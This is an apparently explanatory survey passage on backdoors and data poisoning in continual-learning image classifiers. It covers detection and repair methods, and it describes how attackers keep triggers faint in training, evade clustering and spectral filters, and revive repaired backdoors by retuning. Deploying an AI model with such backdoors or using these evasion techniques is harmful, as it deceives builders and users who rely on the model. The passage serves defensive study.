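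STRIP checks individual inputs while the model is in use. It blends the suspicious image with many clean ones and records the model's predictions. A harmless picture of a truck gives varied predictions when other pictures cover it. A picture with a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's class whatever lies on top. STRIP measures the variety with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. Low entropy across the blended images means suspiciously consistent predictions. Nguyen and colleagues checked the model after each of the ten tasks, and the entropy for triggered images was in much the same range as for clean ones. Blending probably weakens a faint trigger along with the rest of the picture, so the predictions vary as they would for any other image.

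A builder that relied on these two checks would have concluded that its model was fine.

#### Fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning is the repair that takes the least effort. The builder trains the finished model a little more on stored clean images to try to weaken the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues found that doing this with 1,200 images barely weakened it, with an ASR of 98.96% after ten passes through the data and 97.02% after 20. Accuracy on clean images held up.

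This is to be expected, given how the attacker made the trigger. To help it survive later tasks, the attacker repeatedly updated a practice model on clean data and readjusted the trigger after each update. Fine-tuning on clean images is more of the same kind of training.

#### Feature shift tuning, step by step

A classifier has two parts. The first turns an image into a feature vector, and the second, a layer of weights $w$, turns the features into a class. Plain fine-tuning starts from weights that already fit the clean data well, so it barely moves them. Feature shift tuning forces them to move:

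1. The builder stores a small number of clean images from every task.
2. It records the current classifier weights $w^{\text{old}}$, which may contain the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.
3. It replaces them with random values.
4. It trains the model on the stored images with an extra penalty for resembling the old weights.

In the last step, the builder minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta, w) + \alpha \langle w, w^{\text{old}} \rangle \quad \text{with } \lVert w \rVert \text{ held constant}$$

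where $\theta$ stands for the model's other trainable weights. The inner product $\langle w, w^{\text{old}} \rangle$ is large when the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones, so the penalty pushes them apart. The number $\alpha$ sets how hard it pushes. Holding the length of $w$ constant prevents training from lowering the penalty without limit just by making the weights larger. As the classifier changes, the features have to shift too, which is where the method gets its name.

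The results for all the repair attempts are as follows, with accuracy and ASR in percent.

| Repair | Stored images | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 62.43 | 99.56 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,200 | 10 | About the same | 98.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,200 | 20 | About the same | 97.02 |
| Feature shift tuning | 1,200 | 10 | 56.87 | 0.00 |
| Feature shift tuning | 1,200 | 20 | 53.75 | 0.00 |
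| Feature shift tuning, larger $\alpha$ | 1,200 | 10 | 55.31 | 0.00 |
| Feature shift tuning, larger $\alpha$ | 600 | 10 | 40.53 | 0.00 |

Feature shift tuning removed the backdoor in every configuration. The new classifier was trained only on clean images, which rarely activate the prompt used for images containing the trigger, so it did not learn to link that prompt to the attacker's class.

The repair lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 8.7 percentage points with 1,200 images, and by almost 22 points with 600. The original classifier had learned each class from about 120 images, while its replacement had six per class in the larger set and three in the smaller. Longer training made the results worse, probably because the model started to memorise the few images it had. On this evidence, a builder that can store only a very small sample per supplier may do better to accept some risk than to run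 the repair.

The builder also has to decide whether to repair the model without knowing whether it needs repair. Neither detection method gave a warning, so a builder with a clean model would see the same test results and lose the same accuracy by repairing it. A new supplier could also plant another backdoor next year, so one repair would not protect the model permanently.

Nguyen and colleagues call the method impractical for these reasons, and because it needs past data that the builder may not keep in their setting. They suggest monitoring or pruning prompts as alternatives that might not need stored samples, but didn't test either. They also note that some of their chosen defenses may not suit continual learning, so a version of feature shift tuning adapted to it might lose less accuracy.

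### Does a repaired model stay repaired?

An ASR of 0% means that the known trigger no longer works, but the model may still retain some of what it learned about the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) examine this problem by treating a backdoor as one more task that a model has learned. The model first learns the clean task, then the backdoor task, and finally an "unlearning" task that the defender designs. They define complete removal as eliminating the backdoor's effects while leaving the model about as accurate on ordinary inputs as one that never had a backdoor.

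Forgetting is usually a problem in continual learning, but it helps a defender here if the model forgets the right task. Earlier research found that a model forgets an old task more thoroughly when the new one is similar. Zhu and colleagues derive a necessary condition from this: the unlearning task must be aligned with the backdoor task and orthogonal to the clean task. This means it must act on the features that the backdoor uses and avoid those that ordinary classification uses.

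A simplified calculation for a single small training step shows the idea. Let $g_u$, $g_c$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the error on the unlearning, clean and backdoor tasks, and let $\eta$ be the step size. The step changes the other two errors by approximately

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta \, g_c \cdot g_u, \qquad \Delta L_b \approx -\eta \, g_b \cdot g_u$$

To keep clean accuracy unchanged, the defender needs $g_c \cdot g_u = 0$. To make the model worse at the backdoor task, it needs $g_b \cdot g_u$ to be clearly negative, so the step has to push the weights that serve the backdoor in the opposite direction. Plain fine-tuning on clean images does neither. Those images contain no trigger, so $g_b \cdot g_u$ can be close to zero, and the backdoor remains. This fits the 97% to 99% that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

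The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so it has to approximate it. Zhu and colleagues follow the general approach of adversarial unlearning, which includes I-BAU. The defender looks for changes $\delta$ that mislead the model when applied to clean images and trains the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{clean}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{other}}}\big[\ell_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta(x + \delta), y)\big]$$

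The first term keeps the model accurate on the clean reference set $D_{\text{clean}}$. The second uses $D_{\text{other}}$, the clean images outside the attacker's target class. The paper's contribution is a better way to find $\delta$, so that $\delta$ resembles the real trigger and leaves the main content of the image intact. An extension of the method handles cases where the target class is unknown.

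A more thorough method still requires the builder to store data, because both terms in the formula need clean images. Zhu and colleagues assume that a company downloads a finished model from a public platform and cleans it once, using a clean dataset too small to train a new model from scratch. In continual learning, that dataset would have to represent every earlier supplier's classes, because the builder can't keep a training step orthogonal to a task without data to measure that task.

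#### How a removed backdoor comes back

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the need for complete removal with three recent repair methods, BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU, which had all reduced the ASR to a low level against a range of attacks. They then used a "retuning attack" from Min and others, training each repaired model for a few more epochs on a dataset with only a small number of poisoned samples. In most cases, the ASR rose above 80%. Models that had never had a backdoor largely resisted the same treatment.

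The comparison with clean models makes this result convincing. If a handful of poisoned samples could plant a new backdoor that quickly, the clean models would have been affected too. The repaired models must have kept traces of the old backdoor that further training could build on. Zhu and colleagues report that their own method leaves much less of the backdoor to revive, and that the ASR stays low after reactivation attempts.

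A builder with several suppliers could carry out the retuning attack on itself during normal operation. This would happen if it repaired the model and then trained on a new delivery containing a few samples with the old trigger. Suppose the builder of the X-ray system repairs its model in autumn 2029 and accepts new scans from hospital A in 2030. If the dishonest employee is still there, fewer altered scans than before might be enough to restore the backdoor. This is an inference from experiments with single models, since Zhu and colleagues did not study a sequence of suppliers, but the attack does not depend on who runs the training.

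Dropping the suspect supplier would not be a complete defense, because the attacker may not need to deliver more data. Zhu and colleagues describe a second type of attack, in which the attacker only sends inputs to the repaired model and observes its outputs. From these, the attacker works out small image changes, different for each input, that trigger what is left of the backdoor.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't try to revive their backdoor after feature shift tuning. This method changes the classifier more than many others do, so it may leave less of the backdoor behind, but the 0% attack success rate shows only that the original trigger had stopped working.

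### How likely is it that the stored data is poisoned?

All these repairs assume a clean reference set. Researchers can easily arrange this because they know which images carry the trigger. A builder that saves part of each delivery doesn't know, so it may save some of an attacker's images too.

In the ImageNet-R experiment, 25 of about 24,000 images are poisoned. If the builder draws 1,200 at random, the probability that it catches at least one of them is

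$$1 - \binom{23{,}975}{1{,}200} \Big/ \binom{24{,}000}{1{,}200} \;\approx\; 1 - 0.95^{25} \;\approx\; 0.72$$

The approximation works because each poisoned image has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives these values.

| Stored images | Share of the data | Expected number of poisoned images | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1% | 0.5 | 41% |
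| 600 | 2.5% | 0.6 | 47% |
| 1,200 | 5% | 1.25 | 72% |
| 2,400 | 10% | 2.5 | 93% |

Changing the sample size doesn't avoid the problem. A larger set gives a better repair, as the drop in accuracy from 57% to about 40% showed, but is also more likely to contain poison. Nor does it help to draw the same number of images from each class. The attacker's class has about 120 images, 25 of them poisoned, so if the builder saves six, the chance of including at least one poisoned image is 76%.

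The harm that one or two such images would do is hard to predict. They would make up around 0.1% of the reference set, about the same share as the 25 did of the original data, and that share was enough to plant the backdoor. But the absolute number is much smaller, and the attack mostly failed when Nguyen and colleagues poisoned fewer than five images in the full training set. A random sample of 1,200 has a less than 1% chance of containing five or more poisoned images.

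Feature shift tuning could still be vulnerable if its reference images are contaminated. Its new classifier learns the attacker's class from six images, so if one carries the trigger, the classifier sees the trigger in a sixth of its examples of that class. The retuning attack also trains briefly on a small dataset with a few poisoned samples, which suggests that a repair using contaminated reference images could partly revive the backdoor. No experiment has tested this for feature shift tuning in continual learning, so for now the ASR of 0% applies only when the reference images are clean.

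Some builders can avoid the problem by collecting their own data for the repair. A company that sells a product classifier, for example, could take six photographs of each product. It would need no one's permission to keep them, and no supplier could have tampered with them. The photographs might look different from the suppliers', which could make the repaired model somewhat less accurate. A builder of medical systems can't do the same because it has no patients of its own.

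### What replay buffers do to a backdoor

Many builders who store past data do so to replay it in later training, rather than to keep a reference set for repairs. A poisoned image is more worrying in replay data than in an archive, because each replay reinforces the backdoor.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of replay methods under attack, covering five methods with a buffer of 500 images. Three of them, DER, DER++ and ER-ACE, mix stored samples into later training. The other two, GEM and A-GEM, use stored samples to adjust each update so that it does less damage to earlier tasks. None was designed as a defense. In each experiment, the attacker poisoned 5% of the images in every task and changed their labels to the target class.

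This attacker is far more aggressive than a single supplier with 25 images. A random buffer of 500 images would contain about 25 poisoned ones and is almost certain to contain some. The test therefore shows how replay behaves when the stored data is contaminated, unless the method happens to select clean images.

The next table shows the ASR in percent for two of the three attacks. BadNets adds a small white square to the corner of an image, and "latent" is the attack by Guo and colleagues that ties the backdoor to stable neurons. Lin and colleagues split the image benchmarks CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet into 5, 10 and 20 tasks.

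| Method | BadNets, CIFAR-10 | BadNets, CIFAR-100 | BadNets, Tiny-ImageNet | Latent, CIFAR-10 | Latent, CIFAR-100 | Latent, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 13.07 | 45.08 | 28.19 | 9.17 | 30.99 | 35.14 |
| DER++ | 33.59 | 40.66 | 22.11 | 15.56 | 42.12 | 29.80 |
| ER-ACE | 52.10 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 25.40 | 11.20 | 68.10 |
| GEM | 47.22 | 2.45 | 2.93 | 18.20 | 14.50 | 20.25 |
| A-GEM | 14.23 | 44.91 | 46.52 | 20.10 | 38.60 | 40.20 |

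The ASR ranges from 0.84% to 68.10%, with both extremes coming from ER-ACE. ER-ACE and GEM almost completely resisted BadNets on the two larger benchmarks, but had the highest ASRs of the five methods on CIFAR-10. The third attack, CBACL, had similar results, with ASRs on the larger benchmarks under 4% for these two methods and between about 41% and 51% for the other three. Nothing in the design of ER-ACE or GEM obviously explains why a simple white square works half the time on one dataset and almost never on another. A builder couldn't use these figures to choose a method to protect a new dataset.

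The figures may also be unreliable, because each comes from a single training run and some accuracies are strange. On CIFAR-100, DER++ scored 39.81% when trained on clean data and 61.78% under the latent attack, although poisoning shouldn't make a model that much better. In the CBACL test on Tiny-ImageNet, DER++ has exactly the same accuracy and ASR as another method, AFLC, which looks like a copying error. Lin and colleagues report three further runs for one combination, DER++ on CIFAR-100 under BadNets. Those runs averaged 35.8% ASR and 42.9% accuracy, compared with 40.66% and 33.03% in the main comparison. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little. The broader finding, that a replay buffer doesn't reliably protect against a backdoor, is more reliable because it holds across many of the combinations.

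In Lin and colleagues' comparison, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of between 1.46% and 40.77%, much lower than the 97% or more that it left in Nguyen and colleagues' prompt-based learner. The two studies used different attacks and learners, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that fine-tuning does some good against backdoors that weren't designed to survive it. AIR, a replay method meant to protect continual learners from inputs that an attacker changes after training, did worse than having no specialised defense. Its ASR exceeded 50% in eight of nine tests and reached 79.71%, so its protection evidently doesn't extend to poisoned training data. Lin and colleagues' own method, which screens each delivery before training and keeps no past images, had the lowest ASRs in the study.

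#### A decoy pattern

Umer and Polikar proposed a defense specifically for learners that replay old data. They had earlier shown that a hidden pattern in the training data can make a continual learner fail on a task it has already learned. The attacker's pattern has to be faint to stay hidden, so the builder trains the model to respond to a second, more conspicuous pattern. The builder then adds this second pattern to the inputs when using the model. If an input also contains the attacker's pattern, the builder's stronger pattern should override it. The builder doesn't have to know what the attacker's pattern looks like or which class the attacker is targeting.

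The defense depends on the trigger being faint when the model is in use, but the attacker has to hide it only from people who inspect the training data. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker makes the trigger three times stronger during use than in training. A decoy that overrides a faint trigger may not override the stronger one. The attacker could strengthen the trigger further in an automated system, where no one looks at the incoming images.

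## Can poisoned samples be caught while a supplier's batch is still in hand?

A builder who has to delete a delivery after training can still inspect it before training and remove any poisoned samples found, which then cannot plant a backdoor. This needs no archive, so it is possible at every retention level. But the builder doesn't know the trigger, and in a clean-label attack every altered image has the correct label, so a filter has to find some other difference between poisoned and clean samples.

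### Filters that look for a separate group

Suppose a label-flip attacker puts trucks with a trigger into the cat class. The trained model labels them "cat" because of the trigger, and labels real cats "cat" because of their ears and fur. The feature vectors of the two groups should therefore differ, even though the predicted class is the same. Two filters from 2018 look for that difference.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a filter that needs no trusted data:

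1. The builder trains a model on the delivery as it is.
2. For each class, it collects the output of the last hidden layer for every sample with that label and compresses these vectors to a few dimensions.
3. It splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centers and assigns each sample to the nearer one.
4. It decides whether either group is poisoned.

K-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the builder still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The builder can compare the groups' sizes, because clean classes split roughly in half in the experiments and a much smaller group is suspicious. It can also calculate a silhouette score, which is high when the groups are compact and far apart. The test that takes the most computation is to train a second model without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the second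 model labels most of the supposed cats as trucks, they were mislabeled.

In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, Chen and colleagues found that k-means put the poisoned samples in a different group from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. All of these attacks changed labels. The retraining test can't work against a clean-label attack, because a model trained without the altered cat images would still classify them as cats.

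Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank individual samples. For one class, let $R(x_i)$ be the feature vector of sample $x_i$, $\bar{R}$ the class average, and $v$ the direction in which the vectors vary most. Each sample gets the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The builder removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains. It has to guess how many to remove, and the recommended number is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned samples it considers possible. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 250 mislabeled images (5% of one class), the backdoor had an ASR of about 90% before filtering. The filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images, and retraining brought the ASR to within a percentage point of a clean model's.

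Tran and colleagues also derive a condition under which this is sure to work. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and the features of clean and of poisoned samples each have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the two averages $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poison}}$ must satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

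With 5% poison, the averages have to be about $11\sigma$ apart. With 25 poisoned images in a class of 120, as in the ImageNet-R attack by Nguyen and colleagues, about $5.4\sigma$ is enough. A supplier who provides a single class has to put all its poison there, which makes the poison easier to filter out.

Both filters need extra training. In continual learning, the builder would train a throwaway copy of its model on the new delivery, filter the delivery, and train the real model on what remains. The copy has to train on the poison first because this makes the trigger stand out. When Tran and colleagues applied their method to raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Researchers are still refining the method for other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code. In that setting, poisoning 1% of the training data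 gave an ASR of 100%.

A builder can also leave the poisoned samples in and change how the model is trained. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) proposes a way to train a clean model on poisoned data by changing the training objective to keep the model from memorising the trigger, so the builder doesn't have to know which samples are poisoned, or whether any are.

### Poisoned samples that stay mixed in

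Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form separate groups in feature space. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this holds for a range of earlier attacks, then designed two that violate it.

In an ordinary label-flip attack, the model learns the trigger so strongly that the features of poisoned samples separate from those of clean ones. Qi and colleagues add the trigger to images from all classes but leave the correct label on half of them in one attack and on two thirds in the other. The trigger alone no longer predicts the label, so the model must also use the rest of the image, and the features of poisoned and clean samples become more alike.

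The correctly labeled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full trigger on the finished model. The Adaptive-Blend attack cuts the trigger into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each poisoned image.

The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that four filters removed from CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs with 150 poisoned images each. Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image. SCAn and SPECTRE are later filters that also rely on separate groups.

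| Attack | ASR with no defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| An earlier clean-label attack | 93.6 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Removing most of the poison may not be enough. Spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the clean-label poisoned images, yet a model retrained on the remaining data still had an attack success rate of 40.8%. SPECTRE reduced that rate to 1.6%.

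Other clean-label attacks are harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes one with no visible trigger in the training images. The researchers used spectral signatures to pick out 135 suspect images from 800 in the attacked class, 100 of which were poisoned. In most of the class pairs they tried, none of the 135 were poisoned, whereas a random selection would have included about 17 poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering also works poorly on subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel.

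A supplier of one class can use only part of Qi and colleagues' method, because the full method also needs correctly labeled images of other classes. When they left those images out of Adaptive-Blend, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and the ASR fell to 9.1%. A supplier of a whole task has several classes and could use the full method. Either supplier can use a faint trigger in training and a strong one when attacking the trained model, as Nguyen and colleagues' attacker did.

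Anti-backdoor learning doesn't rely on separate groups, and Qi and colleagues did not test it, so their results don't show whether it would resist these attacks.

### Screening every delivery in a continual learner

Lin and colleagues built their filter into a continual learner that has one expert per task. A frozen pretrained image network turns each image $x$ into a unit-length feature vector $u(x)$, and each expert consists of one additional layer and a classifier.

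When a delivery arrives, the builder first checks the labels. If the task covers classes 21 to 30, a class 4 label must be wrong, so the builder sets that image aside as suspect.

Next, it splits each remaining class into two groups with k-means. This means choosing centers $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, and assigning each image $x_s$ to a group $z_s$, so as to minimise

$$\sum_s \lVert u(x_s) - \mu_{z_s} \rVert^2$$

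Let $r$ be the smaller group's share of the class. If $r$ is above 0.35 and the class has at most 1.5 times as many images as the median class, the builder keeps everything, because the class probably contains two natural varieties. Otherwise, the builder adds the group with the smaller average distance to its center to the suspects, because images with a common trigger should resemble each other more than ordinary images do. The builder also keeps every image in any class with fewer than ten.

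The new expert then trains for five passes on the images that remain. After this warm-up, the builder calculates a prototype for each class $j$ from the set $H_j$ of its retained images:

$$S_j = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{1}{|H_j|} \sum_{x \in H_j} u(x)\right)$$

The suspects get a second chance. Whichever expert is most confident about a suspect proposes a new label $y'$ for it. The builder compares the gradient that the suspect would produce under this label, $g(x, y')$, with the gradient from the prototype of class $y'$, $g^{\text{ref}}_{y'}$:

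$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(g(x, y'),\, g^{\text{ref}}_{y'}\big)$$

If $d(x)$ is below a threshold, set at 0.4 or 0.5 in the experiments, the image returns to the training set with its new label. For example, a truck mislabeled as a cat can return with the label "truck". The expert then trains for one more pass on the combined set.

The gradients here cover only the classifier weights for class $y'$, which makes the test simpler than it looks. For a linear classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, this gradient is

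$$g(x, y') = (p_{y'} - 1)\, h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the classifier's input and $p_{y'}$ the probability it assigns to $y'$. The factor $p_{y'} - 1$ is negative for both the suspect and the prototype, so it cancels in the cosine. The test therefore measures how similar two feature vectors are. Lin and colleagues mention this cancellation and caution that numerical deviations from it are not evidence of a separate mechanism. They also present a chart in which gradients separate the suspects better than features do, but the two measures use features from different parts of the model.

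Finally, the builder recalculates the prototypes, including the relabeled images, and stores them to route new inputs. An input $x$ goes to the expert $i^*$ with the nearest prototype:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \, \min_j \lVert \tilde{S}_{i,j} - u(x) \rVert$$

where $\tilde{S}_{i,j}$ is the final prototype of class $j$ at expert $i$. A builder under a strict "model only" contract may not be allowed to keep these prototypes, which can also raise privacy questions of their own.

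### How well did it work?

Lin and colleagues tested their method against the same three label-flip attacks as the replay methods, at 5% poisoning. The table gives its results in percent.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean data | BadNets, accuracy / ASR | Latent, accuracy / ASR | CBACL, accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.30 | 99.10 / 0.37 | 99.02 / 0.31 | 99.17 / 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.20 | 90.94 / 0.07 | 92.15 / 0.12 | 91.50 / 0.45 |
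| Tiny-ImageNet | 93.45 | 91.19 / 0.15 | 92.05 / 1.20 | 91.80 / 0.50 |

The ASR never exceeded 1.2%, and accuracy was at most 2.3 points lower than after training on clean data. These results again come from single runs, but a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100 under BadNets, with three runs per variant, supports the main finding. The experts' average ASR was 27.54% without filtering or relabeling and 0.08% with the full method.

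It is less clear which parts of the method are necessary. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Parts in use | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label check and splitting | 55.68 | 3.22 |
| With warm-up | 61.78 | 1.19 |
| With warm-up and relabeling | 90.67 | 1.47 |
| With prototype routing as well | 90.21 | 0.07 |

Here, relabeling improves accuracy by 29 points, which suggests the splitting step throws out a lot of good images. But in the three-run experiment, the method was about as accurate without relabeling (91.36%) as with it (91.16%). Lin and colleagues don't explain the conflict. If the three-run result is right, a builder could delete the suspect images and avoid the risk of putting poisoned ones back into training.

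The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the new method trains on each delivery for six passes and the others for one. The extra passes may account for part of the new method's lead in accuracy, but probably not for its low ASR, which was still only 0.45% on CIFAR-10 when Lin and colleagues reduced the warm-up to a single pass.

The new method's accuracy figures are also inconsistent, like those of some replay methods. In the tests that varied the warm-up, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 92% to 94%, compared with 99.10% in the main results for the same attack and poisoning rate. The new method's figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

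### Could the label check explain the low ASR?

The attacks change labels to a fixed target class, and in class-incremental learning that class belongs to only one task. In any other task, the label check finds every mislabeled image because the target label shouldn't be there. With one target class, this would happen in four of the five CIFAR-10 tasks, nine of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 19 of the 20 Tiny-ImageNet tasks. Lin and colleagues did not report a run with the label check alone, so the contribution of the clustering is unknown.

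Routing probably helps as well. After the label check, only one expert has training examples of the target class. A triggered image from another task normally goes to an expert that was not trained on that class and is therefore unlikely to predict it. Even if the filter missed all the poison in the target class's own task, the average ASR on CIFAR-100 might be only around 10%, because nine tenths of the test images would go to other experts.

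A competent attacker would not give a builder labels from the wrong task. A malicious supplier of cat pictures would send only cat pictures, correctly labeled, and the label check would find nothing. The check would also be useless for the X-ray system, because all three hospitals supply the same two classes, so a scan with a flipped label would still have a permitted label.

A clean-label attack also removes the difference that the splitting step relies on. The pretrained network can tell a truck labeled "cat" from the real cats because it is a truck, with or without a trigger. In a clean-label attack, the altered images really are cats, and only the faint trigger distinguishes them. The pretrained network has never trained on that trigger, so training hasn't amplified it in the way Tran and colleagues found necessary.

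Some indirect evidence suggests that the splitting could still work. L2P chooses prompts using features from a frozen network. The trigger of Nguyen and colleagues changed which prompts were chosen, so at full strength it must change those features noticeably. But the trigger is only a third as strong in the training images, and Lin and colleagues ran no clean-label attack that would show whether this is enough.

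Even if k-means found the altered images perfectly, the 0.35 rule could still miss them. A clean-label attacker replaces images without making the class bigger. If it alters 43 of 120 images, the smaller group is 36% of the class, and the builder keeps the altered images. For the bird photographs, the attacker altered most or all of its delivery, so there may be hardly any clean images to compare with.

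In the X-ray example, the attacker might alter 25 of 5,000 normal scans. K-means would more likely split the scans by a larger difference, such as scanner type. The builder might then set aside the scans from one type of scanner and train on the poisoned ones.

The separate experts might still limit the damage. If a truck with the cat supplier's trigger goes to an expert trained on trucks but never on cats, the backdoor does nothing. The attacker would have to make the trigger strong enough to change the routing too. Hospital A's attacker wouldn't need to, because scans from hospital A would probably go to the expert trained on that hospital's data.

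Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the filter, and that triggers closer to the clean data could get past it. They prove that the splitting works under certain conditions, one of which is that clean and poisoned samples have clearly separate centers. Qi and colleagues' attacks violate that condition.

### What can a builder guarantee without old data?

A builder can also watch how much each delivery changes the model. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse what this can achieve for learners that use a weight penalty, such as EWC. In their general form of the penalty, a matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly training on task $t$ resists changing the weights in each direction. Their attackers aim to lower the model's overall accuracy, not to plant backdoors, but the results show what a builder can hope for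 when it sees only one delivery at a time.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of the changes | Type of change | Does the error still shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited | Consistent shift | No guarantee |
| A fixed share | Unlimited | Shift or random noise | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Shift or random noise | Yes, with a check between tasks |
| A fixed share | Limited | Random noise | Yes |

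A one-number example shows why a consistent shift is so hard to resist. Suppose the model has to learn a value $w^*$, and every supplier reports it with the same error $\Delta$ added. Each update mixes the old estimate, with weight $c$, and the new report, with weight $1 - c$. The average error $m_t$ then follows

$$m_t = c\, m_{t-1} + (1 - c)\,\Delta$$

and approaches $\Delta$. The builder could resist the suppliers by keeping $c$ very close to 1, but then it would hardly learn from honest data either. Nothing in the data distinguishes a dishonest shift from a real change.

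The prospects are better if only a few deliveries out of many are poisoned. A large jump in the weights is a warning sign, but an honest delivery can also cause one by correcting a model that earlier poison had damaged. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two updates in a score,

$$d_t = \lVert P_t (w_t - w_{t-1}) - Q_t (w_{t-1} - w_{t-2}) \rVert$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights after task $t$, and the matrices $P_t$ and $Q_t$ cancel the influence of everything before those two tasks. In the experiments, a score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five raised an alarm. The builder then returns to the model from before the last two deliveries, because the score can't show which of them was poisoned.

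This requires only recent versions of the model and statistics on how sensitive the error is to each weight, not stored samples. But if the builder has already deleted the earlier delivery, discarding two updates permanently loses what the model learned from it. Keeping each delivery until the next one has passed the check would be safer, though the supply contract would have to allow it.

For linear regression with $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$, Hu and Duan prove that the final error is at most of the order of

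$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\, T}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. Twice as many poisoned tasks require four times as many tasks overall for the same bound. A company with hundreds of deliveries could benefit from this, but it means little for a system with three hospitals.

If many deliveries contain random noise of limited size, rejecting suspicious ones could leave almost no training data. The builder instead chooses $H_t$ to make the model less sensitive in the directions an attacker would exploit most. In the special case that Hu and Duan analyse, the error then falls roughly in proportion to $1/T$.

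In tests on 100 tasks, 10 of them poisoned, the check detected every attack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, the CIFAR-100 attack was crude, adding 10 to every coordinate of the feature vectors. The tasks were also random samples of the same dataset, so each clean task changed the model in much the same way. Clean data containing new classes would cause larger changes, which could easily hide the effect of 25 faintly altered images.

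The proof of the bound also assumes that the attacker changes only the labels, whereas a clean-label attack changes only the inputs. If a linear model's weights were close enough to the true weights, a backdoor would disappear too, because the model would give nearly the right answer on triggered inputs. But the bound requires a fixed share of the tasks to contain information about every direction in feature space. An attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary data, so the honest suppliers' deliveries contain almost nothing that would correct the weights the trigger uses.

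## Can synthetic data or stored summaries replace past samples?

If the filters miss the poison, the builder trains a backdoored model, deletes the delivery, and has no images left to repair the model with. The builder could keep something less sensitive than the records, such as a generator, a small set of artificial images, or statistics about each class. It could also reconstruct images from the model's weights or collect public data that never came from a supplier.

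A repair uses images both to preserve the model's old skills and to help find or erase the trigger, since methods such as I-BAU need images to try candidate triggers on. A substitute for past samples may work well for one purpose but fail for the other.

### Generators trained on past tasks

In *generative replay*, the builder trains a generator on each delivery before deleting the data. When the next delivery arrives, the builder samples labeled images from the stored generators and mixes them with the new data. The generator is often a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

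A builder that keeps a single generator has to train it on every new task, so the generator forgets too. One countermeasure is to train the generator to imitate its own earlier images, but *Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) notes that this yields increasingly corrupted images over long task sequences. Keeping a separate generator for each task avoids this but takes more storage.

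Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, showed how poisoned data can make generative replay cause the forgetting it is supposed to prevent. Their attacker uses *input-dependent* triggers, which a network $B$ calculates separately for each image. In the main experiments, the data for each task contains three kinds of sample:

- 25% are images with their own trigger and a wrong label, $(x \odot B_{y'}(x),\, y')$.
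- 15% are images with a trigger made for some other image $\hat{x}$ and the correct label, $(x \odot B_{y'}(\hat{x}),\, y)$. They teach the model to ignore any trigger that doesn't fit the image.
- 60% are unaltered.

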